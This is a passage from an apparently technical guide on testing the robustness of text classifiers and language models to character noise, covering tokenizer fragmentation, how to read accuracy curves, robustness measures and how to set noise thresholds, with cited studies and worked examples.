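| Three-letter strings | nat, atu, tur, ure | nat, atu, tue, uee |
| Subword tokens (BERT) | nature | nat, ##ue, ##e |
| Single characters | n, a, t, u, r, e | n, a, t, u, e, e |
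| Bytes | 110, 97, 116, 117, 114, 101 | 110, 97, 116, 117, 101, 101 |

A whole-word model has no entry for "natuee", so it loses the word entirely. An unknown word doesn't favour any label, but a change that produces another real word, such as "not" to "now", gives the model false evidence.

A model that uses n-grams keeps part of the word, here two of the four three-letter strings. How much it keeps depends on the length of the strings. One of Repushko and Chepel's classifiers used strings of one to five letters, giving more weight to those that are frequent in a text and rare elsewhere. On clean text it was the best of four models at sorting documents by type, with a macro-F1 of 0.909. At 30% CER it scored 0.163, barely above the chance baseline of 0.121. A neural network that scans for local patterns of letters and doesn't need exact matches still scored 0.466.

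About a third of the three-letter strings should survive at 30% substitution, so missing strings can't fully explain that collapse. Noise also creates new strings, which can push the score towards the wrong class. A macro-F1 so close to the baseline suggests the model gave nearly every text the same label.

Tuning on clean text can make such a model more brittle. In Repushko and Chepel's search experiments, a standard ranking formula did best on clean validation queries when it used six-letter strings, because long strings are very specific. It found every relevant document on clean text, but its score fell to 0.29 at 30% CER, where a method that looks for the closest approximate match scored 0.51. The validation set used to choose a classifier's n-gram length should therefore include some noisy text.

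Models that read single characters don't group letters into longer pieces, so one substitution changes one input symbol and leaves the rest of the word unchanged. Byte-level models, which read the numbers that computers use to store text, work the same way for English, where each letter takes one byte. But both kinds of model have to learn how letters form words, which makes them harder to train. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), byte-level models consistently struggle to match subword models in training efficiency and in performance on later tasks.

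Byte-level models have an advantage when trained on damaged text because they aren't limited by a fixed vocabulary. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) compared subword and byte-level versions of one Llama model on a task that asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Training on damaged examples raised the byte-level version's score from 48.8 to 56.1 on text with its characters spaced apart. The subword version still scored 46.6 after ten passes through the training data.

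### One word through a tokenizer

Token fragmentation is easiest to follow in a single word. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, works greedily from left to right. As *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) describes it, the algorithm repeatedly takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the remaining text. The "natuee" example comes from a film review that Kumar and colleagues damaged at a 5% rate, and the tokenizer handles it like this:

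1. It splits the review at the spaces, which makes "natuee" one word.
2. It looks for "natuee" in the vocabulary and finds nothing. It drops letters from the end, trying "natue" and "natu", until "nat" matches.
3. It looks for the remaining letters, "uee", among the pieces that can continue a word, which WordPiece marks with "##". There is no "##uee", but "##ue" matches.
4. The last letter matches "##e".

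BERT now receives three tokens instead of one. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers it learned in training. It no longer uses the embedding for "nature", and it learned the embeddings for "nat", "##ue" and "##e" from other words. Kumar and colleagues argue that no combination of these three can approximate the meaning of "nature".

A damaged word causes trouble because its pieces are misleading, not because it is split. The same review contains "communicates", which isn't in BERT's vocabulary either, but the tokenizer splits it into "communicate" and "##s", and both pieces mean what they should.

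A changed letter can have other effects. In the same sentence, "and" became "abd", which is in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer produced one wrong token and no fragments. The tokenizer may also reach a point in a word where nothing matches. By the definition in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020), it then replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token, discarding any pieces it had already found. This is more likely when the replacement alphabet contains unusual symbols, which is another reason to draw replacements from the letters of the language.

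Many language models use a different method, byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from single characters and joins them using a table of merges learned in training, as *LoPT* (2025) explains. A wrong letter blocks the merges that needed the original letter, so the word stays in pieces. Those pieces vary by tokenizer. *TokSuite* shows that the GPT-4o tokenizer splits the misspelling "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", the Llama 3.2 tokenizer splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro", and the multilingual BERT tokenizer splits it into "doc" and "##tro". All three treat "doctor" as one token.

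### Does fragmentation cause the loss?

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues proposed fragmentation as the reason for BERT's steep fall, but their evidence was indirect. They showed examples of bad splits alongside falling scores and tried two other tokenizers on a sentence-similarity task. At 10% noise, BERT's score fell from 0.89 to 0.65 with WordPiece, from 0.69 to 0.41 with whole words, and from 0.73 to 0.46 with strings of up to six letters. BERT had learned its embeddings for WordPiece tokens, so most misspelled words and many of the six-letter strings were not in its vocabulary, and the comparison doesn't show that WordPiece is the most robust of the three.

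Their results also include an exception to the rule that long texts hold up better. At 10% noise, F1 fell by 31 points on full film reviews but by only 19 points, from 0.89 to 0.70, on single sentences from reviews. Truncation may partly explain this. The reviews average about 235 words, and if each changed word splits into three pieces, the average review grows to about 430 tokens at this noise level. Many of the longer reviews then exceed BERT's 512-token limit.

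Tao and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in August 2026. They first measured how many tokens differ between the clean and noisy versions of a text, using five tokenizers. Editing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7. Replacing 10% of the characters changed 6 to 10 times as many tokens in total as deleting 10% of the words. Much of that difference arises because a text has more letters than words. In a text of five-letter words, replacing 10% of the characters makes about five times as many edits as deleting 10% of the words.

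Next they trained four models with the same recipe to judge how similar two sentences are. Three read subword tokens, and the fourth, CANINE, reads characters. At p = 10%, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the subword models kept 49–55%. When the noise deleted words instead, all four kept 85–90%. CANINE's advantage appeared only when the noise broke words apart, as the fragmentation account predicts. Heigold and colleagues found a similar gap in their 2017 translation experiment. However, CANINE is the only character-level model in the comparison, and it also differs from the others in its architecture and earlier training.

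Character noise also affects some models more than others, and tokenizers may explain part of the difference. Tao and colleagues tested nine models that turn sentences into vectors, and divided each model's noisy scores by its clean score. Under character noise, the standard deviation between models averaged 14.2% of the mean. Among models that share a tokenizer, it was 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another, roughly half the overall spread. Other similarities may account for some of this reduction, since the nine include two sizes each of MiniLM, BGE and E5, and models from one family have similar training. Even so, testers shouldn't expect one model's curve to apply to a model with a different tokenizer.

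Tao and colleagues point out that the number of changed tokens doesn't fully explain how much an edit affects the model. Deleting a word shifted the model's representation of the sentence about three times as much as respelling one, even when both edits changed the same number of tokens. This is probably because the fragments of a respelled word still carry some information about the original.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found evidence for this in larger language models. Damaged fragments received a disproportionate share of the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each token gets. When the researchers reduced that attention, accuracy fell further, by as much as 31 points on mathematics problems, so the model must have been using information in the fragments.

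Zhu and colleagues also ruled out the simpler explanation that damaged text lowers accuracy because it is longer. They compared typos with filler such as "um" and "you know", which adds tokens but leaves every word intact. Filler lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on mathematics problems from 84.5% to 84.0%. Changing one letter in 10% of the words lowered it to 70.6% for neighbouring-key errors and 56.9% for swapped letters.

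The number of fragments is a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. In a further test on a model with 70 billion parameters, typical scanning errors broke up words more than swapped letters did, yet accuracy on mathematics problems was 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swaps, against 95% on clean text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce pieces the model has often seen before. Each figure comes from only 100 problems, but the 12-point gap is probably not due to chance. Uniform random letters should produce mostly unfamiliar pieces, which would make them one of the more damaging kinds of noise for a subword model.

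### Choosing between tokenizers

*TokSuite* gives the most controlled comparison of current tokenizers. It trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, using the same architecture, initialization and mix of training data and changing only the tokenizer. It then tested them on easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, in clean and altered versions prepared by native speakers. The table shows, for six of the models, the average accuracy on clean text and the share of that accuracy lost when the text changed.

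| Tokenizer | Clean accuracy | Lost to English noise | Lost to English spelling and grammar errors | Average loss, all alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 76% | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| Comma | 84% | 11% | 5% | 22% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 80% | 14% | 4% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 | 87% | 15% | 11% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| Aya | 84% | 19% | 14% | 26% |
| All 14 models | 84% | 15% | 11% | 24% |

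A large vocabulary evidently doesn't protect a model from changed letters. TokenMonster has 32,000 tokens, learned from English text alone, while Aya's vocabulary is about eight times larger and covers many languages. The researchers think TokenMonster does well because it limits how many ways the same word can appear as tokens, for instance with and without a capital letter. However, its robustness came with the lowest accuracy on clean text.

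The byte-level model did worse than the CANINE result would suggest. It lost the least accuracy to spelling and grammar errors but was close to average on noise. On English neighbouring-key errors, the category most like random substitution, it lost 19% of its accuracy, compared with an average of 18%. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and a byte-level token covers very little text, so ByT5 saw about 100 gigabytes while the model with the Gemma 2 tokenizer saw 471. But when the researchers trained four models on equal amounts of text, they found that this difference didn't account for differences in robustness. The sample is small, because all the general English questions are variants of the same 40. The safest conclusion is that reading characters or bytes removes fragmentation but doesn't guarantee a flatter curve.

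Using a larger model only partly solves the problem. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters lost an average of 26%, 26% and 22% of their clean accuracy, respectively, across all alterations. Size made a noticeable difference only in the noise category.

### Why tasks differ

The same model with the same noise can give very different curves on two tasks, because the texts in one task may contain more evidence for the label than the texts in the other. A report of a football match may mention the teams, the score, the goals, the league and the manager. A classifier can lose most of these words and still recognise the topic.

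The sentiment of a short review may depend on one word. In "not good", the three-letter word "not" has a 27% chance of being damaged at p = 10%. The chance that "not" is damaged while "good" stays intact is 18%. The classifier then loses the negation, and the only readable word suggests the wrong label.

Tao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 to sort news items into four topics and to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They then tested the models with uniform random substitution.

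| Model and task | Clean | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news topic | 67% | 67% | 62% | 46% |
| 1.5B, sentiment | 90% | 79% | 71% | 57% |
| 7B, news topic | 76% | 76% | 76% | 61% |
| 7B, sentiment | 91% | 83% | 71% | 55% |

The larger model lost no accuracy on news topics up to p = 20%, a rate that damages two in three five-letter words. On sentiment it lost 20 points over the same range, and at p = 30% its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison is imperfect because news items are usually longer than single review sentences, so both text length and type of task affect the difference. The clean accuracy of 76% is also low for this news collection.

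Similarly, Repushko and Chepel's n-gram classifier collapsed at 30% CER when distinguishing four types of document, but still scored 0.796 at separating documents from literature. They attribute the higher score to vocabulary that differs throughout the text, so that scattered errors remove only a little of the evidence. The types of document differ more in layout and in set phrases, which are long strings and therefore more likely to contain an error.

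Zhu and colleagues tested how much irreplaceable evidence matters by controlling which text they damaged. They added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems, then damaged either the text needed for the answer or an equally long irrelevant stretch. Damaging the necessary text lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for the irrelevant text, which is within the margin of error. In a separate analysis of problems that the models had solved on clean text, the answer became wrong 77% of the time when a swap hit a number, and 33% of the time otherwise. A damaged number is especially harmful because it usually looks like another valid number, and nothing nearby shows what it should have been.

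The same applies to any classifier whose labels depend on an amount, a product code or a negation. A tester can check for this by substituting characters at a low rate, such as 5%, and looking at which words were changed in the documents that went from correctly to incorrectly classified. If the same few words keep appearing, the classifier depends on very little evidence, and its accuracy curve will fall early however long the documents are.

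## Reading the accuracy curve

An accuracy curve has five features to check, in this order: the clean score, the chance baseline, the initial slope, any sharp fall and the final level. The example here is the invented classifier of customer messages, which scored 95% on clean text and 91% at p = 5%. Suppose its 1,000 messages are split evenly between two classes, so the chance baseline is 50%, and the tester continues up to p = 30%.

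| p | Accuracy | Drop in points | Retention | Chance-adjusted retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 94% | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 5% | 91% | 4 | 96% | 91% |
| 10% | 84% | 11 | 88% | 76% |
| 20% | 72.5% | 22.5 | 76% | 50% |
| 30% | 58% | 37 | 61% | 18% |

Accuracy on clean text is the first thing to check, because a flat curve means little if it starts low. In Repushko and Chepel's comparison of classifiers that tell documents from literature, the most noise-tolerant model was the control trained only on line lengths, whose accuracy on clean text wasn't far above chance.

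The gap between a classifier's starting accuracy and the baseline is how much accuracy it can lose to noise before it does no better than a coin flip. For the invented classifier, that gap is 45 points.

The initial slope matters most for ordinary typed text, which contains few errors. For each percentage point of noise, accuracy here falls by 0.5 points up to p = 2%, by 1 point between 2% and 5%, and by 1.4 points between 5% and 10%. The initial slope is also the hardest to measure, because a one-point drop on 1,000 messages is close to the margin of error.

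This curve has no sharp fall. Its steepest stretch, from 20% to 30%, is barely steeper than the one from 5% to 10%. Small bumps in a real curve are usually due to chance. The smaller language model that Tao and colleagues trained to judge film reviews scored 79% at p = 10%, 81% at 15%, and 71% at 20%. The extra substitutions probably didn't help the model, so the rise from 79% to 81% roughly shows how much chance affects each point.

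The final level is 58%, close to the baseline, and the curve is still falling. A curve that levels off well above its baseline suggests a shortcut such as text length. One that ends below the baseline needs a different explanation. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) compared an ordinary language model with one that reads text as an image, testing both on two-label film reviews with randomly replaced characters. Accuracy fell by 0.6 for the ordinary model and 0.3 for the image-based one. A drop of 0.6 leaves accuracy at 0.4 at most, which is worse than guessing. A model that generates its answers can score this low if it outputs something other than the two labels, because the scorer counts that as wrong.

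### Drop, retention and area

The table uses three measures, each calculated separately at every noise level. With S(p) for the score at noise level p and b for the chance baseline, they are

drop = S(0) − S(p)

retention = S(p) / S(0)

chance-adjusted retention = (S(p) − b) / (S(0) − b).

The drop in accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret in practical terms. At p = 20%, the classifier misroutes 225 more messages per 1,000 than it does on clean text.

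At the same noise level, retention is 76%, but this overstates how much of the classifier's ability is intact, because random guessing alone would score 50 of the remaining 72.5 points. Accuracy above that baseline has fallen from 45 points to 22.5, so chance-adjusted retention is only 50%. A classifier would get the same two accuracies if it labelled 90% of clean messages and 45% of noisy ones correctly and picked labels at random for the rest.

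*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), which introduced a language model that reads bytes, called the adjusted measure the "robustness score". In its test, models chose the best of four continuations of a passage, so it subtracted 25 percentage points from both accuracies, on the grounds that a model scoring 25% has lost all its original capability. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* later used the same score. The score is useless for a model that starts at or near the baseline, because the denominator is close to zero and tiny differences produce huge percentages.

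Adjusting for chance is especially important when comparing tasks with different numbers of classes. At p = 30%, the smaller model in Tao and colleagues' study kept similar shares of its clean accuracy on news topics (69%) and film reviews (63%). Chance accuracy is 25% for the four news topics and 50% for the two kinds of review. After subtracting these baselines, the model kept half of its above-chance accuracy on news and about a sixth on reviews.

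Which of two models is more robust can also depend on the measure. Suppose a second classifier, B, sorts the same customer messages and scores 80% on clean text.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy at p = 20% | 72.5% | 64% |
| Drop | 22.5 points | 16 points |
| Retention | 76% | 80% |
| Chance-adjusted retention | 50% | 47% |

B has the smaller drop and the higher retention, while A has the higher chance-adjusted retention. A also gets more messages right at this noise level, and someone choosing between the two should go by that rather than by a relative measure. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* plots the loss from typos as a percentage of each model's clean accuracy, but it also lists the absolute accuracies in an appendix.

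The area under the curve condenses all noise levels into one figure. Divided by the width of the range, it is the average accuracy between zero and the highest rate tested, P:

area = (1/P) ∫₀ᴾ S(p) dp.

You join neighbouring points with straight lines, multiply the average height of each stretch by its width, add the results and divide by P. For classifier A, this gives 78.0% over the range from 0 to 30%. Averaging its six scores would give a higher figure, 82.4%, because four of the six noise levels are at 10% or below. The choice of range matters even more. If the test had stopped at p = 10%, the area would have been 90.4%.

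The area also gives every noise level in the range equal weight, though the levels are rarely equally likely in real input. Tao and colleagues' two models have almost the same area on film reviews, 75.6% for the smaller and 75.8% for the larger, but the larger model was four points more accurate at p = 10% and two points less accurate at p = 30%. If a user knows roughly how noisy the input will be, the accuracy at that level is more useful than the area.

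### A plateau and a collapse

A curve that stops too early can be misleading. Suppose a tester misspells a growing share of the words in Reuters news stories and classifies the stories by topic with a support vector machine. For text, this classifier usually gives each known word a weight for or against a topic and adds up the weights.

To see how much of the accuracy is due to chance, we need the size of the largest class. Of the 3,019 test documents Thoma lists in a standard version of the Reuters collection, 1,087 belong to the class "earn", for company earnings. A classifier that always answered "earn" would be right about 36% of the time, and more often in versions that leave out the small classes. The last column below uses 36% as the baseline.

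| Words misspelt | Accuracy | Retention | Chance-adjusted retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| 70% | 83% | 94% | 90% |
| 100% | 40% | 45% | 8% |

Accuracy falls by 5 points as the share of misspelt words rises from 0 to 70%, then by another 43 as it rises to 100%. A plateau like this is possible because news stories repeat the evidence for their topic. By Thoma's count, the "earn" stories in the training set average 104 words. A story of that length still has about 31 intact words when 70% are misspelt, and a few words like "profit" or "dividend" are enough to identify it. When every word is misspelt, the classifier recognises almost nothing and tends to give every story the same label, which would explain why accuracy is so close to the baseline.

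Someone who stopped testing with 40% of the words misspelt would see accuracy fall by one point. Extending that line to 100% predicts an accuracy of 85.5%, more than twice the 40% accuracy in the table. The earlier result is good evidence about text in which 40% of the words are misspelt, but it doesn't support a general claim that the classifier is robust to noise, because the redundancy that protected it was running out.

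The collapse looks more abrupt when the horizontal axis shows the percentage of words damaged than it would if the axis showed the percentage of letters replaced. If all words have five letters, replacing about 21% of letters damages 70% of words, and replacing half of the letters still leaves 3% of words intact. The range from 70% to 100% of words therefore covers most of the letter scale. This range is also closer to practice than "100% of words" suggests, since replacing 30% of letters already damages 83% of five-letter words.

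A classifier trained on misspelt stories would probably be more accurate at high noise levels. A misspelling that recurs in the training stories can get its own weight, so the classifier can still use some misspelt words. It therefore helps to check what text each classifier was trained on before comparing two published curves. If a study retrains at every noise level, each point on its curve belongs to a different classifier, and the curve shows little about how any one of them would perform on unexpected noise.

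### Curves that cross

A classifier that leads on clean text can end up last under noise, as happened in the papyrus study. To find out how accurate automatic handwriting recognition must be before papyrologists can use its output, Repushko and Chepel took published editions of 63,846 Greek texts, containing 18.6 million letters. They removed everything a recogniser could not detect on the papyrus: accents, capitals, punctuation, spaces between words and the editors' restorations of lost text. They then corrupted the remaining letters at exact error rates between 1% and 50%. They trained every model on clean text only.

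Their 3:1:1 mix of substitutions, insertions and deletions, with uniformly random letters, is milder than pure substitution because an insertion leaves all the original letters in place. At 20% CER, their n-gram model scored 0.678 with the mix and 0.587 with substitutions alone, so most models would probably score a little lower on the test defined here than their curves suggest.

One task uses 1,776 papyri that specialists had already sorted into four types, such as letters and records of information. The largest type has 569 papyri. A classifier that always chose it would have an F1 of 0.485 for that type and zero for the other three. The average of these four scores is the chance baseline, 0.121. The table compares the n-gram model with the character network.

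| | N-gram model | Character network |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 on clean text | 0.909 | 0.811 |
| Macro-F1 at 30% CER | 0.163 | 0.466 |
| Retention at 30% CER | 18% | 57% |
| Chance-adjusted retention at 30% CER | 5% | 50% |

The n-gram model's curve stays nearly flat and then drops sharply, much like the invented curve for news stories. The model lost little up to 10% CER, but lost more than half of its clean score between 20% and 30%. The character network declined gradually and was the best of the four models from 25% upwards.

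Such curves cross when the features that make one model more accurate on clean text are also the easiest to damage. Exact strings are excellent evidence of a set phrase as long as the phrase is intact, while the character network's looser patterns distinguish the types less sharply but survive more errors. Differences in training can also move the crossing point. In this experiment, the neural models learned from less data than the n-gram model because some of their data was held out to determine when to stop training. Repushko and Chepel say this explains part of the gap on clean text. With equal data, the character network might have taken the lead at a lower error rate.

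The n-gram model is the better choice for clean or lightly damaged text, but a curve that stopped at 10% CER would not show that the other model overtakes it at higher error rates. The error rate at which two curves cross is therefore often more useful than either model's average accuracy, provided the tester has some idea whether real input will fall above or below it. The kind of error also matters here, since the n-gram model lost far less accuracy on real recogniser output than on random substitutions.

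Accuracy curves also cross at lower noise levels. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* compared two models that choose between options described in words: Laya, which anyone can download, and Jev, which is available only through its maker's interface. After fine-tuning, Laya led on clean English requests, 97.3% to 96.1%. When 20% of the words had random typos and the text also had swapped words and no punctuation or capitals, Jev led 94.3% to 91.6%.

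In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered well-known test questions without changing the correct answer, for instance by adding typos, extra spaces or paraphrases. A single alteration changed the relative ranking of the language models in 63% of cases. Alterations to words, including typos, lowered the eight models' average accuracies by 6.5 to 9.4 points, taking the most harmful alteration for each model and test. That spread of about three points is enough to reorder models that start within a point or two of each other, so a change in rank doesn't imply a large difference in robustness. Reports of a change in rank should give the accuracy gap between the models before and after the alteration, with an interval around each.

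### Fitting a decay rate

Some studies summarise a curve by fitting a formula to it. Tao and colleagues used exponential decay:

S(p) / S(0) = A·e^(−kp) + (1 − A).

The decay rate, k, determines how quickly the score falls, and 1 − A is the share of the score that no amount of noise removes. For the nine sentence-embedding models in the main experiment, A was about 1, so the formula reduces to e^(−kp) and the score halves at p = 0.69/k.

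Across the nine models, k ranged from 5.68 to 8.70 when characters were replaced, which puts the halfway point between p = 8% and 12%. When whole words were deleted, k ranged from 1.41 to 1.57, and the halfway point was at 44% to 49% of the words. The models therefore differed quite a bit in their response to damaged words, though they reacted almost identically to missing ones.

The survival formula for a string of n letters, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−np) when p is small. We would therefore expect the fitted decay rates of 6 to 9 if the score depended on strings of about six to nine letters staying intact, or roughly a word and its surroundings. This is only an analogy, but it connects the fitted rates to the damage described earlier.

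The fit isn't equally good everywhere. The table compares its predictions with the shares of the clean score that the models actually kept.

| Noise | Predicted by the fit | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters replaced | 42–57% | 51–63% |
| 10% of words deleted | 85–87% | 87–89% |
| 30% of words deleted | 62–66% | 63–65% |

For deleted words, the predictions are within about two points of the measured scores. For replaced characters at p = 10%, they are six to nine points too low at the two ends of the range. Tao and colleagues fitted each curve to noise levels up to 50%, and a formula that fits reasonably well overall can still be inaccurate at one level. Many users care about the 10% level, so the measured score is the better one to use there.

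Tao and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula, which replaces e^(−kp) with e^(−(kp)^β) and is the ordinary exponential when β is 1. For character noise, they estimated β at 0.96, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.02, so the simpler formula was adequate by this test. For deleted words, β was 1.18 and the interval excluded 1. A β above 1 makes the curve flatter at the start and steeper later, which contradicts their interpretation that the first few missing words do disproportionate damage. The measured scores also follow this shape. The models lost about 12% of their score when the first 10% of the words were deleted and about 24 points more with the next 20%, which is slightly faster than exponential decay would predict from the first figure.

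These scores are rank correlations, not accuracies. The models in this experiment turn sentences into vectors, and Tao and colleagues compared how similar the vectors in each pair were with how similar people had rated the sentences. The correlation can shift a little with every disturbed word, whereas a classifier's label changes only when the evidence for another label becomes stronger. Accuracy curves are therefore more likely to start with a plateau.

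In their news experiment, the larger language model scored 76% on clean text, 76% at p = 20% and 61% at p = 30%. After subtracting the 25% baseline, an exponential fitted through the first and last of these points gives 65% at p = 20%, which is 11 points too low. An exponential falls fastest at the start, so it can't represent a plateau followed by a sharp drop, whatever the value of k.

The decay rate k also leaves out the clean score, because the formula divides by it. Two models with the same k can differ in accuracy by 20 points at every noise level before accuracy collapses. A fitted rate is a reasonable way to compare many similar curves, as Tao and colleagues did, but anyone choosing a classifier should also look at the measured accuracies.

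### What the average hides

Even a complete accuracy curve averages over classes and documents. At high noise levels, one class often absorbs most of the predictions. Take the invented classifier at p = 30%, where it gets 580 of 1,000 messages right, and suppose the two classes are complaints and other messages, with 500 of each. These are two ways of reaching 58%:

| | Complaints recognised | Other messages recognised | Messages labelled "other" | Macro-F1 |
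|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 290 of 500 | 290 of 500 | 500 | 0.58 |
| "Other" absorbs most predictions | 90 of 500 | 490 of 500 | 900 | 0.50 |

In the second case, a company using the classifier would miss 82% of its complaints, but the accuracy curve would look the same. Macro-F1 partly reveals the problem, but the simplest check is to record how many documents receive each label at every noise level. If one label's share keeps growing as noise increases, the classifier is getting closer to giving every document the same label.

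When classes are unequal in size, accuracy can hide this collapse almost completely. A classifier that labelled every papyrus "documentary" would still be 96.6% accurate.

Averages over documents of different lengths can also mislead. Among the papyri sorted by type, the n-gram model's macro-F1 on clean text was 0.92 for texts of under 100 letters and 0.91 for longer ones. At 10% CER, the model kept 89% of its score on the short texts and 98% on the longer ones. Only 128 of the 1,776 papyri were short, so the losses on them hardly affected the overall curve. The model would do worse on a collection of fragments than the curve suggests, and Repushko and Chepel point out that unpublished papyri are more fragmentary than published ones.

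At very high noise, the pattern reversed. At 30% CER, papyri of 1,000 to 1,999 letters had a macro-F1 of 0.071, compared with 0.163 overall. Repushko and Chepel explain that the longest texts accumulate the largest number of noisy strings that the model has never seen. A classifier would also score that low if it assigned all of these papyri to one type that accounts for only about a sixth of them. Length thus protects texts while enough of the evidence survives, but long texts can all be misclassified together once the noise pushes predictions towards the wrong type. A tester with enough documents should plot separate curves for short, medium and long ones.

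The average also doesn't distinguish documents that are always wrong from those that are wrong only in some draws. *Brittlebench* offers a way to separate the two. Applied to random substitution, it starts with the share of noise seeds for which the classifier gets document i right, aᵢ. If S is the average of these shares, the total variance of the right and wrong answers splits into two parts:

S(1 − S) = variance of aᵢ + average of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ).

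The variance of aᵢ reflects stable differences between easy and hard documents, and the average of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) reflects answers that change with the draw. At an accuracy of 80%, the two add up to 0.16. All of it comes from stable differences if the classifier labels the same documents correctly in every draw, and all of it comes from changes between draws if it labels every document correctly in four draws out of five. With only a few draws, the estimated average of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) tends to be too low. With three draws it is too low by a third on average, and multiplying it by 3/2 corrects for this.

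Romanou and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes to the question accounted for up to half of the variance for a given model. They ran each question once per alteration, so some of that share may come from randomness in the model's answers. If the unstable part is large, a document's label depends heavily on which letters happened to be damaged, and a second scan or a retyped message might well get a different label.

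Finally, the curve doesn't show whether the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its chosen label, falls along with its accuracy. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested models that take several kinds of input at once and corrupted some of those inputs. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. The corruption wasn't character noise, so the figures don't carry over to text classifiers, but a text classifier can also stay confident as its accuracy falls.

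This matters when software acts on confident predictions and passes the rest to a person. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* used clean requests to set a confidence threshold so that at least 95% of the automatic decisions would be right. It then applied the threshold to requests with random typos in 10% of the words, along with swapped words and missing punctuation and capitals. It repeated this test, setting the threshold on a different clean sample each time. In English, Jev's overall accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, but its automatic decisions missed the 95% target in 75% of the repetitions. The fine-tuned Laya's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.9%, and it missed the target in 97% of the repetitions.

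Jev was already more than 95% accurate on clean English requests, so a threshold meant to guarantee 95% accuracy could let more than 99% of them through, leaving almost no margin for extra errors. A tester can catch this by also recording the share of documents above the confidence threshold and the accuracy among them at each noise level. If that accuracy falls below the target at a realistic noise level, the tester should reset the threshold using text with similar noise.

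## Setting a noise threshold and saying what it means

A noise threshold reduces an accuracy curve to one number, the highest noise level at which the classifier is still good enough. That number depends heavily on how "good enough" is defined.

### Four definitions

The table shows the noise threshold under each of four definitions for the invented classifier of customer messages, whose accuracy falls from 95% on clean text to 58% at p = 30%. The thresholds do not yet account for sampling error.

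| Definition | Accuracy required | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum accuracy of 90% | 90% | 5% |
| 90% of the clean score (c90) | 85.5% | 5% |
| Halfway from the clean score to chance | 72.5% | 20% |
| Steepest fall | none | between 20% and 30% |

A fixed minimum accuracy suits a job with a known requirement. If a company needs nine out of ten messages to reach the right department, it doesn't matter how much better the classifier would do on clean text. A classifier that is 80% accurate on clean text misses this 90% minimum even without noise.

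A threshold defined as a share of the clean score suits someone who has already accepted a classifier and must decide how clean its input has to be, such as a library choosing how much to spend on scanning. It also puts different metrics on one scale, which Repushko and Chepel needed because they measured classification by macro-F1 and dating by average error in years.

The halfway point accounts for both the clean score and the chance baseline, so it is useful for comparing models on tasks with different numbers of classes. It is a poor noise limit for practical use because the classifier has already lost half of its advantage over guessing by then.

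A threshold can mark the steepest part of the curve, where a little extra noise does the most harm. *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* (2021), for example, reports that with random token insertions, deletions and replacements, F1 for detecting parallelism and metaphor fell slowly at noise rates below 25% and sharply above 30%. But many curves have no obvious sharp drop. On the invented curve, three more wrong answers at p = 10% would move the steepest stretch down to between 5% and 10%. A curve that decays exponentially is steepest at zero noise, so this definition would put its threshold there.

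### The rule in the papyrus study

Repushko and Chepel, who measured how many recognition errors several tasks on Greek papyri can tolerate, used a share of the clean score with two safeguards. Their rule for c90 works like this:

1. Score the model at each tested character error rate, pooling the predictions from all noise seeds.
2. Divide each score by the clean score to get retention. For dating, where a smaller error is better, divide the clean error by the noisy one.
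3. Use a paired bootstrap to put a 95% interval around each retention figure, and keep the lower end.
4. Start at the lowest error rate and move up until the lower end falls below 0.90. The last level before that is c90.

For c95, the limit in step 4 is 0.95. The result is always a tested level, so a c90 of 12.5% means the model passed at 12.5% and failed at 15%, the next level up.

Using the lower end of the interval means that a model passes only if there is good evidence that it tolerates the noise. A retention of 91% with an interval from 88% to 94% doesn't pass, because 88% is below the required retention.

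The rule requires every lower noise level to pass too, because accuracy can fall and then recover as noise increases. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words and asked language models to find the lines missing from a second copy of a document. For three model families, including GPT-5.2, the score generally fell to a minimum at moderate rates of insertion, then partly recovered as the text approached complete separation into single letters. They suggest that the models process whole words at one extreme and single characters at the other, and that neither method works well in between. A threshold set at the highest passing level, without checking the lower ones, could therefore include noise levels at which the model fails. Random substitution is unlikely to cause a real recovery, because it destroys letters instead of separating them, but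 a chance rise in measured accuracy can lead to the same mistake.

Repushko and Chepel averaged the retention curves of all the models they had trained for a task and applied the rule to the average to get a threshold for the task instead of for a single model.

| Task | c95, average | c90, average | c90, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents or literature | 10% | 20% | 20% |
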